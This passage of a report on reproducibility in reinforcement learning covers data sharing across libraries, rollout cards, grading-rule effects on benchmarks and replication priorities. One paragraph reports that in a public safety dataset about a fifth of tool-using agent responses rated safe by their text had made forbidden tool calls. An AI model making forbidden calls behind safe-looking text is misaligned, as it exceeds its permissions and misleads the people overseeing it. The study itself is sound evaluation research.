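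The lack of data also makes researchers repeat work. To compare its IMPALA with earlier versions, Cleanba had to rerun the earlier programs because nobody had released their raw results. It then added those runs to Open RL Benchmark for others to use.

Libraries vary in how much they share. Dopamine and Sample Factory provide raw data and trained agents, and Tianshou gives the rewards of individual Atari runs. Others, including TorchRL, publish only summaries or plots. The data can also disappear. TF-Agents, a Google library, linked its experiments to an online service that has since shut down. Open RL Benchmark also depends on a commercial service, Weights & Biases. Huang and colleagues list the lack of version tracking for runs as a weakness.

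For language-model agents, Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each set of results. It preserves the full record of each attempt, including the agent's actions, the environment's responses and any failures. It also includes the rule used to score the records and a list of what that rule leaves out. Two teams that disagree about a score could then apply each other's rules to the same records.

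To show that the grading rule matters, Masters and colleagues rescored published model outputs. Scores on simple tests changed little, by 0.6 points on HumanEval (short programming problems) and 1.0 on GPQA (science questions). On τ-bench, which tests the use of software tools, a different grading rule changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The largest shift, 20.9 points, came from MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% if a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. This shift is less worrying than it sounds because the two criteria measure different achievements, and a paper that names its criterion would not mislead anyone.

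Researchers can also use preserved records to answer questions that the original researchers didn't ask. In a public dataset on the safety of tool-using agents, Masters and colleagues found 4,855 responses whose text was rated safe. In 1,002 of them, about a fifth, the agent had made a forbidden tool call.

Saved records of the true game scores would also have helped with Atari. If the study did record clipped rewards for Tianshou, the team could have used those records to correct the results without retraining any agents. Rollout cards don't stop researchers from choosing a flattering metric, though, and privacy or licensing can prevent them from publishing full records.

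### One reference implementation or several

Researchers disagree about whether everyone should use the same implementation of each algorithm. Huang and colleagues want researchers to reuse existing baseline runs instead of training their own, which works only if everyone accepts the programs that produced them. Janssens argues that without a common standard, a comparison gives only a relative result, so it is hard to tell whether a new algorithm is a real improvement. Hundal and colleagues instead want developers to keep testing several implementations against one another.

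PPO almost has a reference implementation already, because Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL both follow the last version of OpenAI's code. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, Engstrom et al. and Andrychowicz et al. also examined the details of that version.

The drawback of a reference implementation is that much of what researchers know about PPO's details may be true only of that program. Developers must also choose between copying the reference and correcting it. CleanRL copied OpenAI's handling of time limits, and Stable Baselines3 corrected it. Both choices had good reasons, but the difference now complicates comparisons.

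A single implementation would also make differential testing impossible, because there would be nothing to compare it with. Copying code between implementations makes such testing less effective. CleanRL and Baselines make the same mistake in handling time limits, so comparing them would never reveal it. A result that holds in several independently written programs is much less likely to depend on one program's quirks. But independent programs take more work, and when they disagree, researchers still have to find out why.

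Researchers can get most of both benefits by using the reference implementation while they develop a method and then repeating the main comparison in an independent one. Comparing two algorithms on ten games, with five runs per algorithm on each game, would take 100 runs, or about 700 GPU hours. That would be enough to check a large overall lead, but not a small one.

### Choosing which claims to replicate first

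Hundal and colleagues recommend replicating notable studies that treated implementations as interchangeable. Two of their reasons for choosing the 2017 study of DDPG, that it was simple and well documented, only make a replication easier. A team that wants to find the claims most at risk could proceed as follows:

1. **Look for mixed implementations.** Start with papers that ran competing methods in different libraries.
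2. **Compare the margin with a plausible library gap.** In Janssens's repeated batches on HalfCheetah, TD3 scored 10% to 13% lower in Stable Baselines3 than in the other two libraries. A lead of 5% between libraries is therefore doubtful, while a lead of 100% is much safer.
3. **Put heavily used claims first.** A wrong recommendation does more harm if later papers have built on it.
4. **Train only the baseline in both libraries.** If its two scores differ by much less than the published margin, the choice of library probably doesn't explain the result, and the team can move on to the next paper.

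By these criteria, Wolk and colleagues' claim that one agent was unusually robust is a good candidate. It was the only agent from Stable Baselines3, and a team could test the claim by training the same agent in RLlib, without repeating the other five. Raghunath and colleagues' study of wireless networks also qualifies, because it used two SAC implementations and found only marginal differences. The study by Beukman and colleagues can wait, since all five of its designs used SAC and the reported lead was wide.

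### Adoption by 2026

NeurIPS has asked for a reproducibility checklist since 2019, according to Huang and colleagues, and its *Main Track Handbook* still refers authors to a submission checklist. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, required a checklist in 2026 but made code submission optional. These checklists help readers find the code and settings, but authors can complete one honestly and still compare methods from two different libraries.

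Reviewers at the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) are better placed to notice this. Under the RLC reviewing guide, some check a paper for technical errors and others judge whether its claims match its evidence.

Replications also have a more visible outlet. In 2026 NeurIPS ran a track for reproducibility papers, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reviews. The track strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it. Some research groups go further. *Our Policy for Reproducibility & Transparency in Research* requires every paper from one group to provide its code, results data and set-up details, including software dependencies.

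Tianshou's developers told Hundal and colleagues that they already planned automated comparisons with other libraries. Tianshou's *Releases*, up to version 2.0.0 from December 2025, list related work but no such comparison. Version 1.1.0 added tools for running many seeds and computing the statistics that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Version 1.2.0 added tests that check whether training gives identical results before and after a change to Tianshou's own code. These tests can catch accidental changes, but an algorithm that was already wrong would still pass if its results stayed the same. The notes for the first test version of 2.0 list "enhanced benchmarking" as one of the main things missing, and the notes for the final version don't mention it.

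Tianshou's project page describes another set of tests, which train an agent with every algorithm and fail if any agent doesn't reach a consistent level of performance. They would catch a broken algorithm, but probably not one that scores 10% lower than its counterpart in another library.

CleanRL has come closer to a comparison across libraries. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report* plots a new version of CleanRL's Atari PPO against run data from Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and Baselines. But the Tianshou curve shows rewards from separate test episodes, while the other curves show returns during training, so even an exact copy of Tianshou's PPO might not match that curve.
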